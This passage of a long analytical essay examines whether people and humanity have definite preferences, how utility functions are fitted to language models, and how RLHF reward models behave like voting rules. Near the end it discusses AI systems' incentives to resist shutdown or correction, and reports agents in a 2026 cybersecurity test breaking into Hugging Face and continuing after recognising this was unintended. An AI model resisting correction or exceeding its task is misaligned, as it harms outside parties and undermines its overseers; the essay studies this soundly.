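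If people have definite preferences, a score of 0.88 suggests that they act on them fairly accurately, and the link with wealth suggests that some people do so more accurately than others. But someone with no view about risk could score 1 by always putting the same amount in each account, because that choice always maximizes a utility function that counts only the smaller account. The index measures how well a person's answers agree with one another, and she may have adopted the rule behind them only when the experiment began.

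Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec (2003) played people an annoying sound and asked whether they would listen to it again for a certain sum, which was low for some people and high for others. Then they asked each person how much she would want for listening to sounds of different lengths. Both groups asked for more money for longer sounds, but those who had first considered the high sum asked for more throughout. A utility function could fit each person's prices quite well, even though an irrelevant number had helped to set their level. Ariely and his colleagues called this coherent arbitrariness. The experiment is the best evidence here that consistent choices need not come from a preference that existed before the questions.

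### The rational inner self

Many economists who study mistakes in people's choices hope to work out what a person would choose without those mistakes. In 2016, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden argued that this approach treats a person as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychologists have no evidence that such an agent exists.

Their argument applies to the canteen customer who takes whichever of the apple and the cake is in front. Even with complete information, perfect attention and unlimited powers of reasoning, she might still want the cake more when it is in front of her. This desire doesn't depend on a false belief or a faulty inference, so correcting her errors doesn't guarantee that she will always want the same dish.

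A defender of definite preferences could reply that she would reject the influence of the dishes' position once she noticed it. Perhaps she would, and her choices would then be mistaken by her own standard. But that standard requires only that she choose the same dish every time, so she could meet it with either the apple or the cake. The criticism succeeds against anyone who assumes that removing people's mistakes would leave their preferences consistent. It doesn't rule out definite preferences when a person's reasons favour one option, such as when she has promised her doctor to eat more fruit.

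### An experiment that could separate the views

Most of these findings fit both views because the experiments tested whether people's answers agree, while the dispute is about where the answers come from. A better experiment would give people different starting points and then the same experience. Suppose researchers randomly divide people into two groups and ask them to price an unfamiliar bet. The first group sees an irrelevant high number beforehand and asks for £6 on average, while the second sees a low number and asks for £4. Everyone then makes many paid decisions about similar bets, seeing their own results but nobody else's prices.

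If people discover their preferences, the two averages should converge, and prices should start to agree with choices. If people construct them, each person's answers may become consistent while the averages stay apart. The feedback must not itself favour a particular answer. For example, showing people their average winnings could push everyone towards the bet's expected value, and the averages would then converge even if people had no preferences to discover.

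Someone who believes that people discover their preferences through practice could always explain a lasting gap by saying that people needed more of it, so both sides would have to agree in advance on how much practice is enough. The result might also depend on the subject. People can find out whether they like a food by tasting it several times, but no similar experience would tell them how much they would pay to save the giant panda.

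### Utility functions fitted to language models

Researchers can return a language model to its starting point and ask it again, which they can't do with a person. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well utility functions fit the choices of 23 models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The models had to say which of two states they would prefer, answering only "A" or "B".

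Mazeika and colleagues treat the utility of each outcome x as varying randomly around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that a model prefers x to y is then:

P(x ≻ y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. If the averages are 1 and 0.2 and both variances are 0.32, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time.

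This description fitted larger models better. In the largest ones, the probability that three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1 per cent, whereas tossing a coin for every comparison would produce cycles in a quarter of cases. In larger models, the utility of a lottery was also closer to the expected utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This result is the most useful because it tests the utilities on a different kind of question, much as Lichtenstein and Slovic compared choices with prices.

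The method hides one kind of inconsistency, however. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and pooled the answers to cancel out the effect of order. If a model always picks the first option, the pooled result is 50 per cent for each option, which looks like indifference. Pooling the canteen customer's choices would also make her look indifferent, and we would lose the evidence that her choice depends on position.

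The models' answers also show something like a preference reversal. In the utilities fitted to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, one life in Japan was worth about as much as ten in the United States, yet the model may deny such a preference if asked directly. Mazeika and colleagues take the pattern of choices to reveal the model's values. One could equally take the direct answer to reveal them, and the pattern to be a product of forcing the model to choose between lives. The coherence of the choices isn't enough to tell which reading is right, just as consistent prices weren't enough in the case of the annoying sounds.

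Tests that vary the wording or format of questions give less reason to believe that models have stable preferences. In 2024, Paul Röttger and colleagues found that models' answers to political questions changed when the models could answer in their own words and when the researchers paraphrased the questions. The following year, Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that several leading models' apparent cultural preferences varied greatly with the format of the question. These studies show that a utility function can fit a model's answers to one form of question without predicting its answers to another. They don't refute the fitted utilities as a whole, because they covered narrower subjects than the study by Mazeika and colleagues.

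The experiment with two starting points would be easier to run on a model than on people. Researchers could give identical copies of the model different opening conversations, let each copy reconsider its answers at length, and compare the utilities that fit each copy's final answers. If the copies ended up with the same ranking from many openings, the ranking would be a property of the model. If each copy became consistent but they ranked the outcomes differently, the openings would have helped to create their preferences.

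## Whether humanity's preferences would converge

Nobody can run the experiment with different openings on humanity, whose members start from different upbringings, religions and interests. If reflection would still lead them all to the same ranking, humanity has a definite preference in a straightforward sense. Convergence would also solve the problem that Harsanyi's theorem leaves the weights unspecified, because when everyone's utility function is the same apart from its zero and unit, every sum with positive weights ranks the options the same way.

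### How much agreement each theory needs

Adding up utilities, as Harsanyi does, requires no agreement, although the less people agree, the more the result depends on how each person's utility is weighted. Contractualism requires people to agree on rules, but not on how to rank every outcome. CEV requires enough agreement for the AI to act, and it requires less to prevent something than to bring it about. On Lewis's theory, humanity as a whole has values only if people everywhere have similar dispositions.

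In *Better Futures*, the philosopher William MacAskill (2025) uses a stricter standard. He calls a future mostly great if it achieves at least 50 per cent of the value of the best feasible future, and near-best if it achieves at least 90 per cent. He often refers to the correct moral view, but says that readers who don't believe in objective moral facts can substitute the preferences they would have after ideal reflection. Two people then agree closely enough if the future one likes best is at least mostly great by the other's standards.

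A future with most of the possible value is hard to achieve if value depends on many things at once. Suppose value is the product of five factors, such as how many people there are and how well their lives go. A future that reaches 80 per cent of the maximum on every factor has only 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent, of the maximum value.

### Shared psychology and mistaken beliefs

In 2008 Yudkowsky argued that human minds must share most of their basic design. A complex organ depends on many genes working together, so it can evolve only if most of those genes are already common. Nearly everyone therefore has the same basic emotions, much as nearly everyone has the same organs. But a shared design can produce different results. For example, almost every child can learn a language, but people speak thousands of different ones.

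Many disagreements also rest on mistakes about facts. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives the example of two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences. Better information could end their dispute. It would not help if both expected the same consequences but one cared more about patients' freedom to choose and the other about pressure on vulnerable patients. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) similarly notes that people can disagree about which facts matter.

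Even if people still disagreed after learning the same facts, they might converge out of humility. One suggestion is that ideal reasoners would know their peers were just as rational, so they would treat their own moral intuitions as weak evidence and defer to a survey of everyone's views. They would then act alike even though their intuitions still differed. Deferring makes sense if the survey estimates something that is true for everyone. If each person is only working out what she herself wants, other people's answers give her much less reason to change her mind.

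### Agreement about more abstract things

Another argument is that people's values conflict less when stated more abstractly. One person loves pizza and hates seafood, and another has the opposite tastes, but both want people to have tasty food. An abstract description has fewer possible states than a detailed one, so some values that conflict in detail must become the same when described abstractly. At the most abstract level, perhaps everyone wants human flourishing.

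A critic replied that people have to act in the detailed world. Suppose we describe every situation as "good" or "bad" and every action as "stay" or "swap". Everyone will agree to swap a bad situation for a good one, but people who disagree about which situations are good will still want opposite things. The defender answered that useful abstractions are not arbitrary. Anyone who studies enough particles moving together will notice that they form two planets in orbit, whatever that person cares about. The defender hopes that human values likewise concern a few natural categories that everyone would recognise.

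The critic has the stronger argument. Two people can recognise the same category of food and still want different meals from a kitchen that cooks only one. If the kitchen can cook both, each gets what she wants because their wishes are compatible, not because they are the same. This solution also fails for someone who can't bear the thought of seafood existing anywhere, and for a sadist, who wants other people to suffer.

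### When the same desire causes conflict

Wanting the same thing can cause conflict. Suppose two people each want to be the most admired person in town, and each gets a utility of 1 for coming first and 0 for coming second. Their desires have the same form, but whatever one gains the other loses. A group that weighs their utilities equally is indifferent about who wins.

In an online discussion of such contests, some participants thought a society could reduce the conflict by having many rankings, so that one person could be best at a computer game and another at tennis. Others replied that people also rank the rankings, and that the best gamer would gladly trade places with the hundredth-best tennis player. Another participant pointed out that even the losers might prefer to compete in a richer and safer world. Rivals for status can therefore agree on many improvements even if they all want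 to come first.

A critic of Nesov's theory objected more generally that no group of humans has ever devoted all its resources to a single goal and refused to reconsider it. But the theory is about reflection rather than behaviour. The critic then described wanting people to live but not wanting to force anyone who chose to die to go on living. Nesov replied that a fixed goal can contain such conditions, but the reply gives no reason to expect everyone to choose the same ones. Nesov also warned that humanity's preference might drift before it settled, leaving people with a different preference from the one they began with.

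### Moorhouse and MacAskill's case against convergence

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that people already agree about the value of health, wealth and autonomy, but these goods are useful for almost any purpose, so people with different ultimate aims all want them. Once everyone has enough of these goods, differences in those aims will matter more. Someone who values only pleasure might choose a life of undifferentiated bliss, which would be nearly worthless to someone who values satisfying many different desires.

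People also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church once endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, under heavy pressure from the US government, its president announced a revelation against new plural marriages. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Pressure can therefore change what people sincerely believe, but agreement that began this way might not last if the pressure ended.

Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people have done little moral reflection so far, and compare reflection to a walk that is at least partly random. Two people who leave the same spot are still close after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles. We can put rough numbers on this. If two people start together and each take random one-unit steps left or right, they are typically about 14 units apart after 100 steps and 141 after 10,000. But if each step also takes them a tenth of the way back towards a common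 point, the typical distance never rises much above 3. The dispute is about whether anything pulls people's views towards a common point as they reflect.

Objective moral facts could make people's preferences converge, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think these facts might seem so alien that people would refuse to act on them or avoid learning them. Without objective facts, each person would have to choose how to reflect, including how much to trust her intuitions and how far she is willing to move from her present views. Even two people who came to want the greatest total happiness would have to agree on which physical systems can be happy and which experiences are best. Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason to expect two people to choose the same answers from so many possibilities. They therefore doubt the common view that humans would converge with each other but not with aliens or AIs, since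 shared human preferences are too vague to settle these questions.

This argument is convincing when applied to a complete ranking of possible futures. It is less damaging to CEV, which can act on partial agreement. People who disagree about the best use of a distant galaxy may still agree that nobody should release a deadly virus.

### Compromise as a substitute

*Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) recommends planning for AI without assuming that ideal reasoners would converge. It compares moral progress to sewing a quilt of many different patches, rather than to seeing one truth more clearly.

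Moorhouse and MacAskill think compromise is a more likely route to a mostly great future than convergence. In one of their examples, Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob about littering. If Bob agrees to recycle and Annie agrees to stop littering, both think the world has improved, although their values haven't changed. On a larger scale, people with ordinary ideas of a good life might be content with the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to those who want as many happy beings as possible.

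Trade is harder when the value each group gets is proportional to the resources it receives. If two such groups divide everything equally, each gets half of what it could have had, and ten groups get a tenth each. They can do better if one use of resources serves more than one group's aims. Suppose one group values bliss and another wisdom, and a society of blissful, wise people gives each group 80 per cent of what it could get from the same resources. Using everything for that society gives both groups 80 per cent instead of 50. Groups with similar values may find less to trade. For example, one temple can't satisfy two religions that both value worship but have different gods.

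Threats could make compromise worse than having no contact. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can threaten to mistreat them unless he gives her what she wants. Suppose people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats and use the rest well. Suppose also that, by Bob's standards, a unit used for threats does 100 times as much harm as a unit used well does good. The total value is then 99 − 100 = −1, so Bob would prefer an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that they have not studied threats in depth. MacAskill's personal estimate of the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, has risen from less than 1 per cent of what it could be to 5 to 10 per cent, partly because of the arguments in the essay.

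A compromise also depends on how much power each side has, the timing of the bargaining and what would happen if the sides failed to agree. It can give many people most of what they want, but it doesn't reveal a preference that humanity already had. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) describes an alternative from political theory, which is to look for principles that people would accept if they were free and equal. This reduces the influence of power, but the result again depends on the conditions a theorist imagines.

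### What surveys show

The World Values Survey has asked people in many countries about their values since 1981. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite its finding that as countries industrialise, people tend to put less weight on tradition and survival and more on self-expression. They doubt that this trend would continue if machines did most of the work.

Countries' values have grown further apart. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev analysed survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022. Values about tolerance and self-expression diverged most, especially between rich Western countries and the rest of the world, while neighbouring countries became more alike.

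Both findings can be true. If support for divorce rose from 30 to 80 per cent in one country and from 25 to 40 per cent in another, both would move in the same direction, but the gap between them would grow from 5 points to 40. The slower country might later catch up or stop. The survey is good evidence against the claim that trade and modern communications are already bringing the world's values together. It is weak evidence about whether reflection would do so, because most respondents had not spent the previous years examining their values.

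### What happens when people deliberate

Deliberative polls come closer. The organisers question a random sample of people, give them balanced information, let them discuss it in small groups and with experts, and question them again. In 2019, James Fishkin, Larry Diamond and their colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. Voters in both parties moved away from proposals popular on their own side. Republican support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79 to 40 per cent, and Democratic support for giving every child a government bond fell from 62 to 21 per cent.

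Discussion does not always change opinions this much. In 2022, Robert Luskin, Gaurav Sood, Fishkin and Kyu Hahn published a study of 2,601 cases, from 21 deliberative polls, in which a small group discussed an issue. They found no strong or regular tendency for the members' opinions to become more alike. In earlier work with Christian List and Iain McLean, Fishkin and Luskin found that deliberation can help people see an issue along a single scale. As with the bears' porridge, this can prevent majority cycles even if nobody's favourite option changes.

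In experiments with 5,734 people in Britain, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues (2024) used a language model to look for common ground. Each member of a small group wrote an opinion on a question, and the model drafted statements that the whole group might accept. The members ranked the drafts and criticised the winner, and the model revised it. People preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average, roughly the effect of four people in a hundred changing sides on an evenly divided issue.

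The participants did move towards agreement, but only slightly. They also discussed policies that people argue about today, while the hardest cases for convergence concern questions that few people have considered, such as how many people should exist. A few hours or days of discussion can't show where centuries of reflection would lead. If reflection resembles a random walk, people could move closer together at first and still end up far apart.

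### Goals formed by persuasion and imitation

Deliberation also changes minds in ways that have little to do with the arguments. A participant may move towards the group's view because she has heard a good argument, because she likes the person who made it, or because she is tired of disagreeing. Her questionnaire answers could be the same in each case.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that humanity gets its goals through this kind of influence in the first place. The goals emerge as billions of people argue with, persuade and imitate one another, and as some ideas spread at the expense of others. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) similarly treats individuals' preferences and goals as products of their social surroundings. If this is right, changing how ideas spread can change what humanity wants, and there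 may be no earlier preference to compare the change with.

Chin and colleagues worry that AI now helps decide which ideas reach people. They cite a 2023 experiment by Gauthier and colleagues with about 5,000 users of the social network X. Turning on a feed ranked by an algorithm made users' political attitudes more conservative, and turning it off did not reverse the shift. They also cite debates in which OpenAI's GPT-4, when it knew a few basic facts about people, such as their age and sex, persuaded them more effectively than human opponents did. Both studies show that software can move opinions without giving people more time to reflect, though neither shows that AI has changed humanity's goals.

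Chin and colleagues say that such influence can pull humanity's goals away from the ideals that people would actually choose. This assumes that such ideals exist, which their own account makes uncertain. They could mean the ideals that would have emerged from conversation, the press and slower institutions, but those channels also favoured some ideas over others. They advise letting goals change slowly enough for people to see whether the new ones make life better. But people would judge the results by standards that had changed along with their goals.

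Persuasion could also produce convergence by itself. If everyone took advice from the same AI system, they might come to agree because the system favoured one answer. Agreement among people who influence each other is therefore weak evidence of a preference they would all reach on their own. The evidence would be stronger if separate groups with different advisers and sources reached the same conclusions without any contact. Deliberative polls in different countries could test this on a small scale, although participants who grew up with the same films, religions and schoolbooks would not be fully independent.

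## Obstacles to making such a preference the goal of an AI

Even if theorists agreed on a definition of humanity's preference and people accepted it, engineers would still have to turn it into a goal for a machine. That machine may describe the world differently from people, can influence what they want, and cannot calculate exactly what the definition implies. Someone would also have to decide whose preferences the machine should use. Companies already face a small version of this problem when they train chatbots on the judgements of many people.

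### Values in a different ontology

An agent's ontology is the set of objects and properties it uses to describe the world. People's values concern things in their own ontology, such as friends, forests and warm houses, but a machine may predict events better with a different one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011), an early paper on this problem, describes a machine whose goal is to keep a space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. If the machine then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, its goal no longer determines which states are better.

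De Blanc's remedy is to translate the states of the new ontology into states of the old one and apply the original utility function to the result. A program looks for translations in both directions that let each ontology predict as accurately as possible what would happen in the other. In his example, an agent wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four squares, then learns that the corridor has five. The program matches the ends of the two corridors and gives the new middle square about an even chance of being either of the two old inner squares. Only the right-hand square then has a utility of 1, as most people would expect.

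If the agent had wanted to stand on the second square from the left, the same translation would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. The original goal doesn't determine whether standing in the middle should count as half a success. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large ontologies.

Some human concepts may have no counterpart in an AI's model of the world. In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth considers someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are. An AI that used her model of the world would make plans for beings that don't exist, and if it used its own model, her wish would refer to nothing. Asking people to rank pictures of possible worlds doesn't solve the problem. They would rank a world low if its news showed mass graves, so the AI might learn to keep massacres out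 of the news rather than prevent them.

A commenter replied that the AI should learn how people would want to revise their own concepts. For example, someone who stopped believing in ghosts might conclude that she had really cared about honouring the dead. This is better than having programmers impose a revision, but the result depends on how she reflects. If she could reasonably revise the concept in several ways, the AI would still have several possible goals.

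### Preferences that the AI can change

An AI that acts on people's preferences can also change those preferences, as the algorithmic feed on X apparently did. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, calls it "performative target shift" when a system's actions change the values by which people will later judge it.

Suppose a music service aims to satisfy a listener's tastes. In January she loves obscure jazz, and the service can satisfy 60 per cent of her requests. If it plays her pop songs for months, she will come to prefer pop, and it could then satisfy 95 per cent. A service that aims to satisfy whatever she wants in December does best by changing her taste. If it aims to satisfy her January tastes instead, changing them doesn't help, and it does better by finding more jazz.

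Fixing the date removes the incentive to manipulate her, although the service might still change her taste by accident. It also commits the service to whatever she wanted on that date. If she later tires of jazz on her own, the service has no reason to stop playing it. This problem is more serious for a whole society. Großmann points out that social norms have changed on gender, sexuality and acceptable speech, so an AI built to satisfy people's preferences as of 1950 would now act on many views that most of their descendants reject.

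One could instead fix the date from which reflection starts. For example, an AI could extrapolate what the people of 1950 would have wanted after learning and thinking more, which might correct some of their prejudices. It could not improve its score by influencing living people, because the calculation would start from people as they were before it existed. But everyone born later would count only to the extent that the people of 1950 would have come to care about them. Moving the date forward every few years would include younger people, but it would also give the AI a reason to influence what they want before the next update.

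### Acting on guesses

No machine could exactly calculate Kosoy's formula or the verdict of Christiano's simulated person, so an AI with either as its goal would have to act on estimates.

The damage from a wrong estimate depends partly on how many options the AI searches. Suppose its estimates are accurate for 999 options in every 1,000, but the other is a disaster that looks better than all the rest. If the AI chooses the best-looking of 10 options, it has about a 1 per cent chance of choosing a disaster. If it searches 10,000, it will almost certainly choose one. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that strongly optimising a measure often makes it stop tracking the goal. The post *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* claims that an approximation of people's values is almost never good enough to optimise.

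That claim is too strong as a general rule, because the kind of error matters. Suppose the options' true values and the AI's errors follow separate bell curves of the same width. The option that looks best out of 1,000 would then be worth about 2.3 standard deviations more than average, compared with 3.2 for the true best. The AI would overestimate its choice, but the choice would still be good. Strong optimisation is dangerous when a few options look far better than they are, and a powerful AI might find such options in untested situations.

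Großmann cites some experimental evidence of this danger. In a 2023 study, Gao and colleagues optimised a learned measure of quality and compared the results with a more reliable standard. As the optimisation became stronger, quality by that standard first rose and then fell.

### Choosing whose preferences count

Someone must also decide whose preferences to include. In an example from Korinek and Balwit, Mark builds a recommendation system to keep people on a social network. He learns that the system increases political polarisation but leaves the system unchanged. It does what Mark wants and harms everyone else, so learning his preferences more accurately would not help.

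Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal in which an AI takes into account the welfare of everyone it affects. They consider this ideal unattainable in practice and instead propose a partial ranking of outcomes, supported by laws, social norms and markets. A partial ranking needs less agreement than a complete one, but someone still has to decide which comparisons it contains. Arrow's theorem and the dispute over who belongs to humanity still apply, even if a programmer leaves the choice unstated.

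Companies that train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ask people which of two answers is better, fit a reward model that scores answers based on those judgements, and then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that if the people are an unrepresentative group of contractors, the chatbot optimises an implicit combination of their judgements rather than society's preferences.

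### Reward models as voting rules

The standard reward model assumes that everyone's judgments come from a single set of scores, plus random noise. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that if people disagree and the comparisons cover all pairs of answers equally often, the model implicitly ranks the answers by Borda count, the voting rule that scores each option by its position in people's rankings.

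Suppose 51 people rank three answers in the order A, B, C, from best to worst, and 49 rank them B, C, A. If everyone compares every pair, A wins 102 comparisons, B wins 149 and C wins 49. The fitted scores make each answer's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, so an answer with more wins gets a higher score. The scores are about 0.71 for B, 0 for A and −0.80 for C.

| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Model's prediction |
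|---|---|---|
| A or B | 51% | 33% |
| A or C | 51% | 69% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

A majority prefers A to each of the other answers, but the model ranks B first. If the company had left C out, the model would have ranked A first.

B may still be the better choice. If each person's first choice is worth 1 to them, their second 0.5 and their last 0, then B has an average utility of 0.745 and A only 0.51. But suppose the larger group values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, and the smaller group values B at 1, C at 0.9 and A at 0.8. Then A averages 0.90 and B 0.54, even though nobody's ranking has changed. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons cannot always reveal which option has the highest average utility.

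A chatbot that advises students on applying to college illustrates the danger. Most of its users come from rich families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. The model therefore learns to leave it out, which matters little to most users but a great deal to poorer students.

As in any Borda count, people could also gain by lying. If 48 of the 51 people who prefer A claimed to rank C above B, A would win 102 comparisons and B only 101, so the model would rank A first.

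Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a model that gives each answer a range of scores, so that disagreement remains visible. They tested it on data in which some people had judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. When users tried to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, a standard reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25 per cent of cases. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced this to 13 per cent, while accuracy in predicting which answers people found helpful fell only from 68 to 66 per cent. This precaution is useful when people disagree about harm, but an answer that a minority badly needs may also have a wide range of scores, and would then be marked down too.

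A reward model has to score even answers that nobody has compared, so it uses their features. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that a model that gives each feature a fixed weight, and is fitted in the standard way, can rank one answer below another even when everyone prefers the first. A Borda count, by contrast, always respects unanimous preferences.

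In an example from Ge and colleagues, each answer has two features. One group of people likes both features equally, while another dislikes the first and doesn't care about the second. For certain answers and group sizes, the best-fitting model gives higher scores for more of the first feature and no weight to the second. If one answer has 0.01 less of the first feature and 0.02 more of the second than another, both groups prefer it, but the model gives it a lower score. Ge and colleagues propose a different rule that always follows unanimous preferences, and follows majority preferences whenever they form a consistent ranking that the model can represent.

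### How much average utility is lost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures how badly an alignment method can serve users on average. It defines a method's distortion as the highest average utility any policy could achieve divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the average utility that was possible. In the paper's model, utilities run from 0 to 1, and a person prefers x to y with a probability that depends on β(u(x) − u(y)), so a higher β means more reliable answers.

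Some loss is unavoidable. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This is about 2.5 when β is 5. To see why, suppose about a fifth of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from any other answer. The rest get 0 from A and 0.1 from every other answer. At this β, the minority almost always chooses A, but the majority chooses less reliably because its preferences are weaker, so A wins about half its comparisons. Every other answer also wins about half of its comparisons. A has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but the comparisons don't show which answer is A.

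RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Developers usually keep the trained chatbot close to the original model, and Gölz and colleagues show that RLHF's distortion can then grow exponentially with β. If developers choose pairs of answers in certain unbalanced ways, the distortion has no upper limit.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback has the lowest distortion possible when each person makes one comparison. It chooses a mix of answers that no other permitted mix beats on average in pairwise comparisons. In the example with 51 and 49 people, it would choose A, because A beats both other answers. But if each person's utilities are 1, 0.5 and 0, A has a lower average utility than B, which RLHF chooses. This can happen because the distortion guarantee only protects users against the worst case.

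### Proposals from 2026

More flexible reward models can also fail to respect unanimity. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, treat written principles as the voters, where one principle favors the more helpful answer and another favors the less toxic one. They prove that such models, including neural networks with one hidden layer of a fixed width, can prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic.

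Hollender and Kraiczy explain that when voters disagree, large score differences in either direction fit the data badly. This limits how far the model can separate answers overall, and most of the separation goes to common comparisons and to answers that differ greatly. A small difference on which everyone agrees may produce too little separation. They prove that a model with fixed weights respects unanimity if the comparisons cover all directions of difference evenly and the answers in every pair differ by the same amount. Real data doesn't meet these conditions, but companies could choose comparisons that come closer to them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the fitting method instead and reports fewer violations of unanimity and majority rule than the standard model.

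*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result, by Xiao and colleagues (2025), that RLHF respects majority preferences if only one person judges each pair. But one person's judgement is a poor guide to the majority's. In the earlier example, a randomly chosen person has a 49 per cent chance of preferring B to A.

An AI can also give different people different answers. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) extend the best possible bound on distortion to every group on a list, even when the groups overlap. They tested their method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training. In the group that did worst, distortion averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for Nash learning. If group membership carries no information about preferences, the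 worst-case bound is no better than before. Someone must also draw up the list of groups, and the method doesn't help when one outcome applies to everyone, as with a climate policy.

A different proposal covers decisions that affect several people. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, argue that RLHF largely avoids the question of how to combine preferences, and that it is unclear what should replace it. They summarise an AI's decisions by their total effect on each feature that people care about, such as the age of the patients who receive kidneys. If each person's utility is a weighted sum of these features, the designer can look for the policy that maximises total welfare while keeping every person's losses below a chosen limit.

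This makes the designer's choices explicit. A rule that nobody may end up worse off than if the AI chose at random doesn't require comparing people's utilities, because it depends only on whether each person gains or loses. Adding up people's welfare does require such comparisons, and Wojtowicz and colleagues take the weight on each person's welfare as given, as Harsanyi's theorem does.

### Postponing the full specification

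Großmann argues that human values define no unique, fixed target for an AI. Designers must decide what kind of target to use, find out what people want, and deal with changes in what people want, some of which AI causes. He finds it more plausible to have an AI follow principles that people reach through a fair process than to assume one correct set of values, but thinks this replaces the original problem with that of defining a fair process.

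The argument is a good reason to reject any plan that treats "human values" as a finished specification. It doesn't show that every goal for an AI is undefined, and Großmann accepts that engineers can achieve narrow, well-specified objectives under restricted conditions. Several proposals therefore leave the full specification for later, as do the role-based standards that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend.

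One proposal is to make the AI uncertain about its goal and let it learn from people. In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a simple model to show why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose a robot thinks its plan has a 90 per cent chance of being worth 10 to its user and a 10 per cent chance of being worth −50. Acting at once has an expected value of 9 − 5 = 4, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits for a user who knows the plan's value and will stop the robot only if the plan is harmful, the expected value is 9.

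If the user decides wrongly with probability e, the value of waiting for her decision falls to 9 − 14e, so the robot does better by acting at once when e is above about 36 per cent. The robot also loses its reason to wait once it is certain what she wants. If it learned her preferences from her behaviour using a wrong model of her mistakes, it could become certain that she wants something she doesn't.

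Researchers have looked for correctable systems, which would accept changes from their operators regardless of what the systems believed about the operators' preferences. An AI with an ordinary utility function has a reason to resist such changes, because they might stop it from pursuing its current goal. If designers reward it for being switched off, it may try to get switched off. In 2015, Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong examined several ways to balance these incentives in a simple model, but found none that met all their requirements.

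Another proposal is to give the AI only limited tasks, such as designing a particular vaccine. The designers would then need to specify one result and the side effects to avoid, rather than rank every possible future. But an AI given a limited task may still act outside it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Großmann cites an investigation in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that agents recognised that the attack was unintended and continued anyway.

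In a later article on CEV for Arbital, Yudkowsky advised against making CEV the goal of the first advanced AI, because he considered it too complicated for a first attempt. He suggested that the first such AI should carry out limited tasks for its operators, and that CEV might suit a later one. Researchers would then have more time to work on the definition and find mistakes while they could still correct them. In the meantime, the AI would serve whoever chose its tasks, so other people would need some way to hold those operators to account.
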